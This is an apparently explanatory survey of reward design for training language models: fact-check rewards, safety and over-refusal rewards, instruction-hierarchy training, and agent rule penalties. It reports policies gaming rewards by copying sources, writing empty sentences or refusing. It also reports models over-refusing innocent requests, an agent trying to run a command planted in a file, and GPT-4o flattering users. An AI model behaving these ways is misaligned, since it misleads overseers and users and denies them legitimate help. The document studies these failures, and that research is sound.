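In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta made the procedure fast enough for reinforcement learning. They had found that the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B made false claims 10 and 13 percentage points more often, respectively, than similar models that don't reason at length. They suspected that training on mathematics and programming had not done enough for factual accuracy. The table shows their procedure applied to an answer about warfarin and ibuprofen.

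| Step | Example | What does it |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the claims | "Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin" | A language model |
| Find evidence | Search results about the two drugs | A search engine |
| Label each claim | Supported or not supported | A language model |
| Calculate the reward | 18 of 20 claims supported | A program |

Only the second step is a lookup, so the check still depends partly on a judge. The labelling model can misread a passage. The extracting model determines what gets checked, so a vague sentence it skips is never tested. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also relies on a model in this way, using a single language model for all the scoring and verification.

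The original version of VeriScore, the tool Chen and colleagues used, took about two minutes to check each answer. They cut this to less than five seconds by running the steps in parallel. They used the fast version only for training and evaluated the finished policy with the original. Both versions follow the same procedure, so they could share some errors.

An accurate claim checker can still be a poor reward. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, compared four models that label claims, using each to train a policy that answers biomedical questions from retrieved texts. Whether the policy could learn from a checker depended on how the checker's labels were distributed during training, not on the checker's accuracy in a separate test. One possible reason is that group normalisation scores each answer relative to the others in its group, and a checker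 that gives almost every claim the same label leaves little difference between their rewards.

### Saying less or saying more

The simplest reward is precision, $F/T$, where $T$ is the number of claims in an answer and $F$ is the number that the evidence supports. An answer with 3 supported claims out of 3 scores 1.00, while an answer with 18 out of 20 scores 0.90, although the second contains six times as many supported claims.

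A policy is more reliable on some claims than on others, so it can raise its precision by leaving out the doubtful ones. Length alone doesn't lower precision. If every claim were equally likely to be right, long and short answers would have the same precision on average.

An all-or-nothing reward, given only if every claim is supported, discourages detail more strongly. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported, an answer with 3 claims gets the reward 86% of the time, and an answer with 20 claims gets it only 36% of the time.

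Rewarding the number of supported claims causes the opposite problem. An answer with 30 supported claims out of 40 would then beat the one with 18 out of 20, despite containing five times as many unsupported claims. Chen and colleagues therefore combine precision with a smaller reward for detail and a judge's comparison:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu w$$

Here $w$ is 1 if the judge prefers the answer to one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. The constant $\lambda$ weights detail, and $\mu$ weights the judge's preference. The 1 in the first denominator prevents division by zero, but it also lowers the scores of very short answers. The table leaves out the judge's term and sets $\lambda$ to 0.1.

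| Claims supported | Precision | Number supported | $F/(T+1)$ | With the detail term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 18 of 20 | 0.90 | 18 | 0.86 | 1.15 |
| 30 of 40 | 0.75 | 30 | 0.73 | 1.08 |

Because of the logarithm, each further supported claim adds less to the detail term. The fourth adds 0.022, and the thirty-first adds 0.003. An answer with 10 supported claims out of 10 would also score 1.15, so the policy gains almost nothing by adding eight true claims if two false ones come with them.

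The reward includes the judge's term because a true and detailed answer can still be irrelevant. In an early experiment, someone asked who Leon Wildes was. The policy wrote that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. A fact check can't detect irrelevance, so here the judge keeps the policy from exploiting the check.

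On six benchmarks, the trained policy's precision was 23.1 percentage points higher on average than the starting model's, and its answers contained 23% more supported claims. A language model chose its answers over the starting model's slightly more than half the time, which suggests that they were no less helpful. This result is weaker evidence than the others because the training reward included much the same comparison.

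### Specifying what the answer should contain

A general bonus for detail doesn't indicate which details matter. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, wrote a rubric for each question, listing required and optional points. Covering all the required points earns 0.8, and only then can optional points earn the other 0.2. They compared this coverage score, $C$, with an all-or-nothing reward, $G$, which is 1 if a language model finds no unsupported sentence. Their full reward also includes a judge's preference, $w$:

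$$R = 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1w$$

They also tested Chen and colleagues' formula with $G$ in place of precision. The table gives results for a policy with 4 billion parameters. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the policy's creative writing to a fixed model's.

| Reward | Fully supported answers (%) | Rubric coverage (%) | Claims per answer | Writing wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.4 | 45.9 | 16.0 | 20.8 |
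| Support only | 41.2 | 33.4 | 11.7 | 10.8 |
| Support, detail and preference | 30.8 | 41.8 | 19.9 | 20.6 |
| Rubric only | 9.7 | 54.6 | 36.0 | 37.6 |
| Support, rubric and preference | 27.3 | 49.9 | 24.9 | 29.2 |

Rewarding support alone nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the policy covered less of what the questions asked for and its creative writing got worse. Rewarding coverage alone had the opposite effects. The combined reward improved all three measures over the starting model, although support rose much less than when it was rewarded alone.

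With a second model, the version based on the formula from Chen and colleagues failed to preserve detail. Claims per answer fell from 19.4 to 8.9, close to the 8.6 when only support was rewarded. The all-or-nothing term probably explains this. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, going from 9 supported sentences to 19 adds only 0.07 to the reward, while one unsupported sentence lowers it by a full point. The combined reward kept 17.8 claims per answer and raised the share of fully supported answers from 20.6% to 38.2%.

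In early runs with that model, training on support alone made answers much shorter within a few steps. Wang and colleagues added a fixed penalty for answers too short to assess, which prevents the most extreme form of this shortcut.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) penalises excessive length to discourage padding and uses a reward model to preserve readability. The reward also has to account for refusals. For short questions, *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for admitting ignorance and 0 for a wrong answer. A policy that maximises this reward should refuse only when its chance of being right is below 10%. A higher reward for refusing would prevent more false answers but also lose more correct ones.

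### Copying the source

Many systems retrieve documents and answer from them, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The simplest way to check whether such an answer follows its sources is to count the words they share. A program can do this without a model, but a copied passage gets a perfect score even if it doesn't answer the question.

Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, trained policies on overlap measures of this kind, which were meant as low-compute substitutes for the criteria AI judges use to assess an answer without a reference. The policies learned to copy their sources word for word. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research abstracts, their average accuracy fell from 0.51 before training to 0.21, counting only answers that a policy stated itself. Across twelve retrained policies, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (correlation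 −0.74). A judge that only compares an answer with its source would still rate the copied text as highly faithful.

A common defence, the format penalty, made the copying worse. Nagori tested the penalty and a cleaning step separately and together, with six matched random seeds. The copy rate was 0.99 with the format penalty and 0.27 with cleaning alone. The penalty was meant to stop the policy from gaming the reward, but the policy could still increase its reward by copying.

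Accuracy fell when copied text replaced the answer, but a policy that answered first and copied afterwards kept its accuracy and only cluttered its output. Repeating the question inside a marked section did not reduce accuracy either.

Copying also distorted the evaluation. RAGAS, a toolkit for assessing RAG systems, returned no faithfulness score for 28% to 41% of answers from the policies that copied heavily, compared with 4% to 7% for the starting model on the same questions. The average scores therefore left out many of the answers that most needed checking.

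A better measure of support doesn't remove the incentive to copy. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, used a model trained to estimate whether passages support a sentence, and rewarded the share of sentences with support. If $\rho$ is the share of sentences that the policy copies, $s_c$ is the support rate of copied sentences and $s_a$ is that of sentences the policy writes itself, the reward is

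$$R = s_a + \rho(s_c - s_a)$$

In one collection of human-labeled answers, 1.9% of copied sentences lacked support, compared with 12.2% of other sentences. At those rates, a policy that increases its share of copied sentences from 30% to 80% raises its reward from 0.91 to 0.96, even though the sentences it writes itself are no more reliable.

Pham and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on this reward, then tried penalties on KL divergence and on copied text, two common defences. All columns except length are percentages. An empty sentence is one that the checker accepts from the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

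| Training | Reward | Copied text | Length in words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected answer present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 87.1 | 38.8 | 73.5 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| Support only | 98.9 | 72.8 | 13.7 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| With KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| With copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 36.9 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

Each penalty limited copying, but the policy then got its reward by refusing or by writing sentences with almost no content. As with the blocked errors in mathematics, preventing one exploit made the policy more likely to use another.

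Their remedy gives credit to single sentences. A sentence earns nothing if at least half its words come from verbatim matches of five words or more, or if the checker accepts it from the question alone. Otherwise its credit depends on $p$, the checker's estimate of the probability that the passages support it:

$$\phi(p) = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\right)$$

The credit is 0 for any probability up to 0.5, 0.58 for a probability of 0.75, and 1 for certainty. The method then compares each sentence with all the sentences in the group's answers. Standard GRPO gives every sentence the advantage of its whole answer, so it also reinforces copied sentences in high-scoring answers. Excluding sentences with zero advantage, it would have reinforced 72.0% of the copied sentences and 75.5% of the well-supported original ones in samples from untrained models.

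Pham and colleagues tested four models on five collections of questions. In the median case, the share of the policy's own sentences that were unsupported fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. Two AI judges rated the answers about as good as the starting model's. Human annotators found that 24.8% of the sentences in one model's answers were unsupported, down from 33.2% before training.

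The test for copying only detects exact string matches, so it misses close paraphrases, although the trained policies usually wrote fewer of these than before training. The policies refused less often when the passages didn't contain an answer, because a refusal earns no credit. In those cases the judge preferred the starting model's refusals.

### Adding fact checks to a reward model

The methods so far build a reward around the fact check. RewardAgent, which Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, introduced in February 2025, starts from an ordinary reward model and adds checks where a prompt calls for them:

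$$r(x,y) = \lambda\, r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) + \sum_{i \in A_x} w_i\, a_i(x,y)$$

For prompt $x$ and answer $y$, $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score and $a_i$ is the result of check $i$. A language model called the router reads the prompt and chooses the set of checks $A_x$. All the weights were 1 in the experiments.

One check covers explicit constraints. A language model finds them in the prompt and writes a Python program to test each one, correcting any program that fails to run. The other check compares the facts in two answers. It identifies where their claims differ, searches for evidence about those differences, and scores each answer 0 or 1.

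Looking up only the claims on which two answers differ saves many searches. If both answers say that ibuprofen and warfarin interact but they disagree about which painkiller is safer, the system looks up only the second point. A false claim that appears in both answers therefore goes unchecked.

Peng and colleagues tested how often the system picked the better of two answers. With GPT-4o mini running the router and the checks, the system averaged 72.5% over three benchmarks, compared with 56.5% for the reward model alone and 45.9% for GPT-4o mini alone. The largest gain came on the harder half of RM-Bench, a set of chat answers that includes factual errors. The reward model chose correctly in 34.6% of those pairs, which is worse than guessing, while the full system chose correctly in 60.2%.

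Removing the factual check lowered overall accuracy on RM-Bench from 73.1% to 54.0%. Removing the constraint check lowered accuracy on instruction following from 75.5% to 60.4%, but slightly raised overall accuracy on RM-Bench, from 73.1% to 74.7%, evidently because a check can add noise to prompts that don't need it.

The best version gathered its evidence from GPT-4o mini's memory, so these results don't show that looking facts up caused the improvement. The average fell to 70.3% when the evidence came from Google Search, which Peng and colleagues attribute to irrelevant or unreliable search results. Without a search, the factual check is a second AI judge with a narrower question, and a policy could learn to exploit that judge's factual errors.

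The system also did better than the reward model at choosing the best of 32 answers and at labelling pairs of answers for training. Both are milder tests than reinforcement learning, where a policy keeps adapting to the errors in its reward.

### Checking only the most doubtful claim

Another way to reduce the cost is to check one claim per answer and choose it well. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, train a second model, the critic, to find the claim most likely to be false. An external check then settles whether the claim is true. If it is false, the critic earns 1 and the policy 0, and if it is true, the policy earns 1 and the critic 0. The two models therefore have opposite goals:

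$$\max_{\pi_g}\ \min_{\pi_c}\ \mathbb{E}\,[R(s, a, c)]$$

The policy $\pi_g$ writes answer $a$ to prompt $s$, and the critic $\pi_c$ picks claim $c$ from the answer. $R$ is 1 if the claim passes the check and 0 if it fails. A perfect critic would pick a false claim whenever the answer contained one, so checking that one claim would show whether the whole answer was correct. But the critic has to be much better than chance, because if 2 of an answer's 20 claims are false, a random choice finds an error only 10% of the time.

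Wu and colleagues trained models to write short biographies, with FActScore as the external check. They compared the method with checking every claim and with training on a reward model. The table shows results for eight-sentence biographies written by an 8-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Correct claims | False claims | Share correct | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | |
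| Reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | |
| Every claim checked | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| Critic and one claim | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

The critic cut the number of checks by a factor of 5.7, and by a factor of 4.4 for four-sentence biographies. The policy made slightly fewer false claims and slightly fewer correct ones than it did with exhaustive checking. FActScore supplied both the training reward and the final measurement, so any FActScore errors that the policy had learned to exploit would not show up in the results. The instructions fixed the number of sentences, which limited how much the policy could gain by saying less.

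Two further experiments with a smaller model show that the method depends on both the external check and a critic that keeps learning. When random labels replaced the external check, the share of correct claims fell from 0.619 before training to 0.607. When the researchers froze the critic, the share rose to 0.825, slightly above the 0.817 reached with a learning critic. But the policy trained with the frozen critic had learned to avoid the kinds of claim that critic picked, and it made only 17.8 correct claims per biography, down from 19.6 before training. The policy trained with a learning critic made 21.6.

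The same thing happened in programming, where the critic proposes a test that the program might fail. Over three rounds, the share of tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% for a frozen critic but stayed above 39% for one that kept learning. A fixed way of choosing what to check can therefore be exploited even when the check itself is sound.

### Limiting the weight of the fact check

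Deep research agents search the web over many steps and write long reports with citations, so they have many facts to check and a great deal of quality that no lookup can measure. *QUEST*, a project by Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, trains such agents with a reward that depends mainly on a rubric:

$$R = 0.75\,s_{\text{rubric}} + 0.25\,s_{\text{fact}}\,s_{\text{rubric}}$$

To calculate $s_{\text{fact}}$, a program retrieves the cited pages and a language model labels each citation supported, unsupported or unknown. The score is the share of supported citations, leaving out the unknown ones, and a report without citations gets 0. Because the formula multiplies this score by the rubric score, a report that fails its task gets a low overall score even if its citations are accurate.

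This removes the reward for writing a few safe facts and nothing else, but it penalizes false citations only lightly. A report with a perfect rubric score and no supported citations earns 0.75, the same as one with a rubric score of 0.75 and perfect citations. Unknown citations don't lower the score once at least one citation has support, so a report with one supported citation and nine unknown ones gets full marks for its facts.

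The rubric score therefore needs its own safeguard against exploitation. When Xie and colleagues had a judge score each report separately, about half the scores were close to the maximum, and good and poor reports became hard to tell apart. They then had the judge compare each report with one by a stronger model, but early in training the policy's reports lost almost every comparison.

Their final version for open-ended tasks has the judge score both reports on each criterion, from 0 to 10. If $J_c$ is the weighted score of the policy's report and $J_r$ is that of the reference report, the result is

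$$\frac{J_c}{J_c + J_r}$$

A result of 0.5 or more gives a rubric score of 1. Results between 0.425 and 0.5 give 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, and results below 0.425 give 0. With a reference score of 0.8, a report that scores 0.75 gets a rubric score of 0.75, and one that scores 0.6 gets 0.25.

If the judge inflates both scores by the same factor, the result doesn't change. Once the policy's report scores as high as the reference, a higher score earns it nothing more. Until then, the policy can still gain from any feature that the judge overrates and the reference lacks.

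The largest QUEST model scored 48.2 on DeepResearch Bench, which grades reports with rubrics, compared with 47.0 for OpenAI's research agent. On Mind2Web 2, which tests whether citations support an answer, the QUEST model scored 30.7 and OpenAI's agent scored 28.0. *DR Tulu 2*, by Chen, Faria and colleagues, has since reported a higher average over ten benchmarks from an open model with only 4 billion parameters.

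Reinforcement learning substantially improved QUEST's reports but slightly lowered its scores on two benchmarks that require expert reasoning. Xie and colleagues compared whole stages of training, so the improvement reflects the combined effect of the rubric, the reference report and the fact check.

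## Harmlessness and advice: which parts of good conduct can be checked

A program can examine the words a model wrote, the commands it ran and the calls it made, but this record lacks much of what makes conduct good or bad. For example, someone caring for a parent and someone planning a poisoning can use exactly the same words to ask how much warfarin is dangerous.

| Situation | What a program can settle | What needs judgement |
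|---|---|---|
| A user asks for a secret PIN | Whether the answer contains the PIN | Whether the answer gives too strong a hint |
| An agent phones a bank for a customer | Whether it called in business hours and proved the customer's identity first | Whether it asked for what the customer wanted |
| A user asks about a dangerous drug | Whether the answer contains a stock refusal | Whether the request warranted one |
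| A user asks who was right in a quarrel | Whether the model sides with whoever is asking | Who was right |

### Why models refuse innocent requests

The simplest check on harmlessness is whether the model refused. *AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) detects refusals by comparing the final answer with a list of set phrases such as "Sorry, I can't comply". If training used only harmful prompts, a policy could get the full reward by refusing everything. It would then also refuse harmless requests, such as how to "kill a Python process" (stop a computer program), which researchers call over-refusal.

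*AlphaAlign* therefore reverses the sign of the reward on innocent prompts:

$$R = \begin{cases} r_f V_f + r_a V_r, & \text{if the prompt is harmful} \\ r_f V_f - r_a V_r, & \text{if the prompt is innocent} \end{cases}$$

$V_r$ is 1 if the answer is a refusal and 0 otherwise, $V_f$ is 1 if the output has the required format, and $r_a$ and $r_f$ are their weights. On innocent prompts, an answer earns a bonus if it doesn't refuse and a reward model scores it above the group's average. The program only matches phrases, and whoever labelled the prompts as harmful or innocent had already made the difficult judgement.

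*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) shows that a learned reward can produce the same failure. The researchers trained a reward model on people's rankings of answers, and the resulting policy got a "perfect" safety score but refused every innocent request in the test set. Only a third of the innocent prompts in the rankings came with a refusal marked as a bad answer, so the reward model had learned from three times as many good refusals as bad ones. These safety rankings made up only 1% of its training data. The researchers fixed the problem by adding a badly ranked refusal to every innocent prompt.

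A model's refusal rate therefore says little about its safety. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models, mostly older ones, and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between refusing innocent requests and complying with harmful ones. Four of them show the range:

| Model | Innocent requests refused (%) | Harmful requests given an unsafe answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
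| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26 | 29.71 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70 | 11.70 |

Two language models judged the answers and agreed closely about which innocent requests a model had refused, but much less about which answers were harmful. Refusals can still be hard to recognise. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes counting them with a filter for rejection words as standard practice, but Al Hasan and Biswas point out that keywords can't reliably identify partial refusals or answers that open with a safety warning and then comply.

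The usual fix is to train and test models on both harmful prompts and innocent ones that look harmful. A model that refused everything would get full marks on AdvBench, which contains only harmful instructions, while one that answered everything would do equally well on OR-Bench, which contains innocent prompts that look harmful. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) uses these benchmarks alongside TwinPrompt and SGXSTest, which pair harmful prompts with innocent ones, so a model that always refuses or always answers can't do well on both halves.

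For training, *Safety for Whom?* (2026) builds such pairs around a single topic. One prompt asks for facts, history or an explanation, and the other asks for something harmful, such as propaganda or incitement. Many of the harmful prompts are deliberately borderline. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, mix harmless prompts into safety training to keep the policy from learning to refuse everything. *SAVeR²* (2026) gives each of its safety rewards a counterpart for harmless look-alikes. One counterpart rewards a correct and helpful answer, because otherwise any reply that wasn't a refusal could satisfy the rewards for harmless cases.

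### Rule-based rewards

OpenAI's rule-based rewards were an early attempt to specify good conduct in more detail than "refuse" or "comply". Mu and colleagues split a safety policy into propositions, which are true-or-false statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology", "expresses an unambiguous statement of inability to comply" and "contains judgmental language". Rules classify combinations of these propositions as ideal, acceptable or unacceptable for each type of request. A request for criminal advice should get a brief refusal without a lecture, while someone who mentions self-harm should get an empathetic reply.

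A language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The method adds a weighted sum of these probabilities to the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{total}}(p, c) = R_{\text{RM}}(p, c) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p, c)$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $c$ is the answer, $\phi_i$ is the grader's probability for proposition $i$ or for a combination of propositions, and $w_i$ is its weight. To fit the weights, the researchers had a model write four answers of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the policy should refuse, these might be an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with forbidden content. For every pair in which one answer should rank higher, the fitting procedure reduces this loss:

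$$\max\bigl(0,\ 1 + R_{\text{total}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{total}}(\text{better})\bigr)$$

The loss is zero once the better answer scores at least one point higher than the worse one. If the helpfulness model gives a forbidden answer 2.0 and a polite refusal 1.5, the loss is 1.5. If the weighted propositions then add 2 to the refusal and subtract 1 from the forbidden answer, the totals become 3.5 and 1.0, and the loss falls to zero. Each type of request has only about 20 weights, so fitting them takes a few minutes on a laptop.

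The propositions are precise, but the grader is still an AI judge and can be wrong. Mu and colleagues tested graders of different sizes on 518 answers that they had labelled by hand. The largest grader was right 93.6% of the time, the next largest 74.8%, and the smallest 43.8%, which is worse than guessing on evenly balanced yes-or-no questions. Policies trained with smaller graders refused more harmless requests, but their safety scores stayed about the same, so a developer who measured only safety would not have noticed how inaccurate the smaller graders were.

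With the largest grader, the method did well. Researchers on the team judged answers without knowing which policy had written them:

| Reward | Answers without forbidden content (%) | Innocent requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6 | 98.1 |
| Helpfulness and people's safety rankings | 100.0 | 84.7 |
| Helpfulness and rule-based reward | 97.3 | 97.0 |

The corrected rankings, shown in the second row, still produced a policy that refused about 15% of innocent requests. The rule-based reward avoided most of these refusals with a small loss of safety. Later work uses a similar method and still depends on a judge. In *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026), a model trained to recognise unsafe content scores both the safety of an answer and whether it refuses needlessly.

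### Safe completions

A rule about when to refuse works badly for requests with both harmless and harmful uses. OpenAI's later method, which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, judges the danger of the answer instead of the intention behind the question. If someone asks how car thieves work, for example, the policy may give a broad overview of well-known methods, but not usable instructions. The reward is a product:

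$$r = h \cdot s$$

The safety score $s$ runs from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance with OpenAI's content policy. The helpfulness score $h$ also runs from 0 to 1. It credits an answer for doing what the user asked or, where that would be unsafe, for explaining why and offering useful alternatives. With some invented scores, three replies to the question about car thieves would compare like this:

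| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Overview with advice on protecting a car | 1 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

If the two scores were averaged, the dangerous answer would receive more than half the reward of the best one. Multiplying them gives it no reward, as a gate would, and gives the bare refusal very little. Multiplication also penalizes a minor violation less than a serious one. But both scores come from reward models, so the formula contains no check. If the safety model fails to detect a danger, the answer keeps all the reward for its helpfulness. A policy can also learn to add disclaimers that raise the safety score without making the answer any safer.

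Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training: one was trained to give safe completions and the other to refuse. Reviewers who were not shown OpenAI's policy compared the two versions' answers to 2,000 real prompts about illegal behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They also found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%, with the rest tied.

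In OpenAI's automated grading, helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale. Some of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest mark. The human comparison is better evidence because the reviewers did not follow the grading instructions used in training, though it covers only one area of harm.

Safe completions didn't improve safety everywhere. Unsafe answers became slightly more common on malicious prompts about illegal acts, although the remaining unsafe answers were generally less harmful. According to *ALTSTEER* (2026), more researchers now train models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals.

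### Safety training graded by programs

A program can often check whose instructions a model followed, even though it can't judge whether an answer about car theft is dangerous. Developers want models to obey an instruction hierarchy, in which the system's rules outrank the application developer's, the developer's outrank the user's, and all of these outrank text that a tool returns. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) turns this hierarchy into training tasks. A high-ranking message sets a simple rule, such as "never reveal the PIN" or "output valid JSON". A second model then writes a lower-ranking message meant to make the model being trained break the rule, and a short Python program tests whether it did.

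The researchers left out requests for dangerous content because grading them would need a judge, which the policy might learn to exploit. They also kept the rules easy to follow, so that a failure would reflect disobedience rather than a lack of skill. To discourage refusals, they included prompts that only look forbidden. In one, the system message contains a password marked as not confidential, so a policy that refuses to reveal it fails.

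Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on these tasks, along with a few for general skills. The model's average score for following the higher-ranking instruction rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests, many of which used unfamiliar tasks that only a judge could grade. On an internal test in which tool output contains planted instructions, the score rose from 44% to 100%. When the system message contained a written safety policy, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, with little change in helpfulness.

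The gains carried over to conduct that no program had graded, but the model needed a written policy to follow. Training taught it to give the policy priority, but people still had to decide what the policy should forbid. The model also did slightly worse in ordinary conversation. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%, and its score on a measure of whether users would like its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

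Leaving out the prompts that only look forbidden shows how a program-graded reward can cause over-refusal too. All four scores below run from 0 to 1, and higher is better:

| Training tasks | Obeying the hierarchy | Avoiding over-refusal | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.957 | 0.773 |
| Without the look-alikes | 0.957 | 0.831 | 0.974 | 0.613 |

Without the innocent look-alike prompts, the model was more obedient and safer but much less useful. The Python programs were the same in both cases and only the prompts differed, so even a check that makes no mistakes needs innocent prompts as well as harmful ones.

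*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) also uses no judge during training. Each task pairs two text-processing instructions, each of which applies to the text of the other. For example, the system message might ask for the user's message to be put inside XML tags, while the user asks for every letter of the system message to change case. Code carries out both instructions to produce one right and one wrong answer for each of 9,544 pairs. The models learned directly from these examples, so there was no reward to exploit.

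The researchers then measured how much of its normal performance a model kept when a lower-ranking message conflicted with its task. Training raised this share by 34.3 percentage points for one model and 19.4 for another on four sets of realistic tasks. Before training, one model tried to run an installation command it found in a file it was analysing. Afterwards, it summarised the file and asked the user first. In a few cases the trained models did better with a conflict than without one, a sign that they had become too defensive. Chen and colleagues did not test attacks designed specifically against their models.

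### Rules for an agent's actions

Agents that act for people can reach the right result in the wrong way, for instance by calling a customer who has asked them not to. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) keeps the reward for completing the task and adds a program that examines each action. The program penalizes actions that break a rule and gives credit for those that fulfil a requirement, such as checking a customer's identity. On TerminalBench, where agents run real commands on a computer, this cut harmful actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt. The agents completed about a tenth of the tasks with or without the penalties.

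A penalty on its own teaches an agent to do nothing, much as a reward for refusals teaches a chatbot to refuse everything. When Li and Shi penalised only mistakes in a theorem-proving task, the policy stopped making real attempts, and its success rate fell to zero in all three runs. General rules had a similar effect in a simulation of airline customer service. The safest way to follow a rule against acting without confirmation was to avoid risky actions altogether, including those the customer needed.

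Li and Shi also tested whether the model could enforce the rules on itself. They trained a small model on customer-service tasks, with penalties from either a program or the model acting as its own critic. One version of the critic changed as the model trained, and the other stayed frozen. The table gives averages and standard deviations over three runs.

| Source of penalties | Violations per attempt | Task success |
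|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.38 ± 0.44 | 0.33 ± 0.47 |
| Self-critic, learning | 0.94 ± 0.05 | 0 |
| Self-critic, frozen | 0.93 ± 0.02 | 0 |

The critic flagged every violation that the program flagged, yet training with it barely worked. Li and Shi attribute this to a false-positive rate of about 6%, by which they mean the share of the critic's warnings that were about actions that broke no rule. The term is also commonly used for the share of bad actions that a judge accepts, and by that definition the critic's rate was zero.

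Group normalisation may explain how so few false alarms could do so much harm. If every attempt in a group breaks the same rule and the critic flags them all, only its false alarms make the attempts' scores differ. A program checking that rule would give no signal in this case, which is better than a misleading one.

The frozen critic also failed, so changes in the critic cannot fully explain the trouble. One could test the explanation directly by adding the same share of false alarms to the program's penalties. The program's results were also uneven. One completely successful run and two complete failures would produce its success rate of 0.33 ± 0.47.

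Rules also can't capture what a customer wants. In the airline simulation, a program could detect a forbidden change to a booking, but it couldn't determine which of several permitted changes the customer had in mind. Among attempts that broke no rule, the self-critic predicted failures much better than the rules did, scoring 0.63 against 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. But using the self-critic as a training reward left the policy with no success, so a judge that is useful for finding failures can still be unfit to train on. Training on the outcome alone raised the average reward from 0.09 to 0.50, while training on the outcome and the rules together raised it only from 0.10 to 0.35.

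### Advice that flatters

Advice can follow every harmlessness rule and contain no factual errors that a lookup would find, yet still be bad because it tells people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

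The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. A user praised for a bad plan, for example, may well give the answer a thumbs-up before the plan has had time to fail.

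OpenAI's tests before the release looked good, as did a trial with a small number of users. But such trials rely partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward, so this one probably shared its bias. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because the trial users had responded well. It completed the release on April 25, changed the model's instructions late on April 27 to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day. It later said the release was "the wrong call" and promised to add tests for sycophancy.

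The account doesn't measure how much each change contributed, but research on learned rewards supports the explanation. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that training increases sycophancy when flattering answers are over-represented among the starting model's highest-scoring answers. The biases that Wang and colleagues planted also spread sooner when the rewarded feature already appeared in good answers. The problem extended beyond GPT-4o. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 11 models that took the user's side in 48% of moral conflicts, whichever side the user was on.

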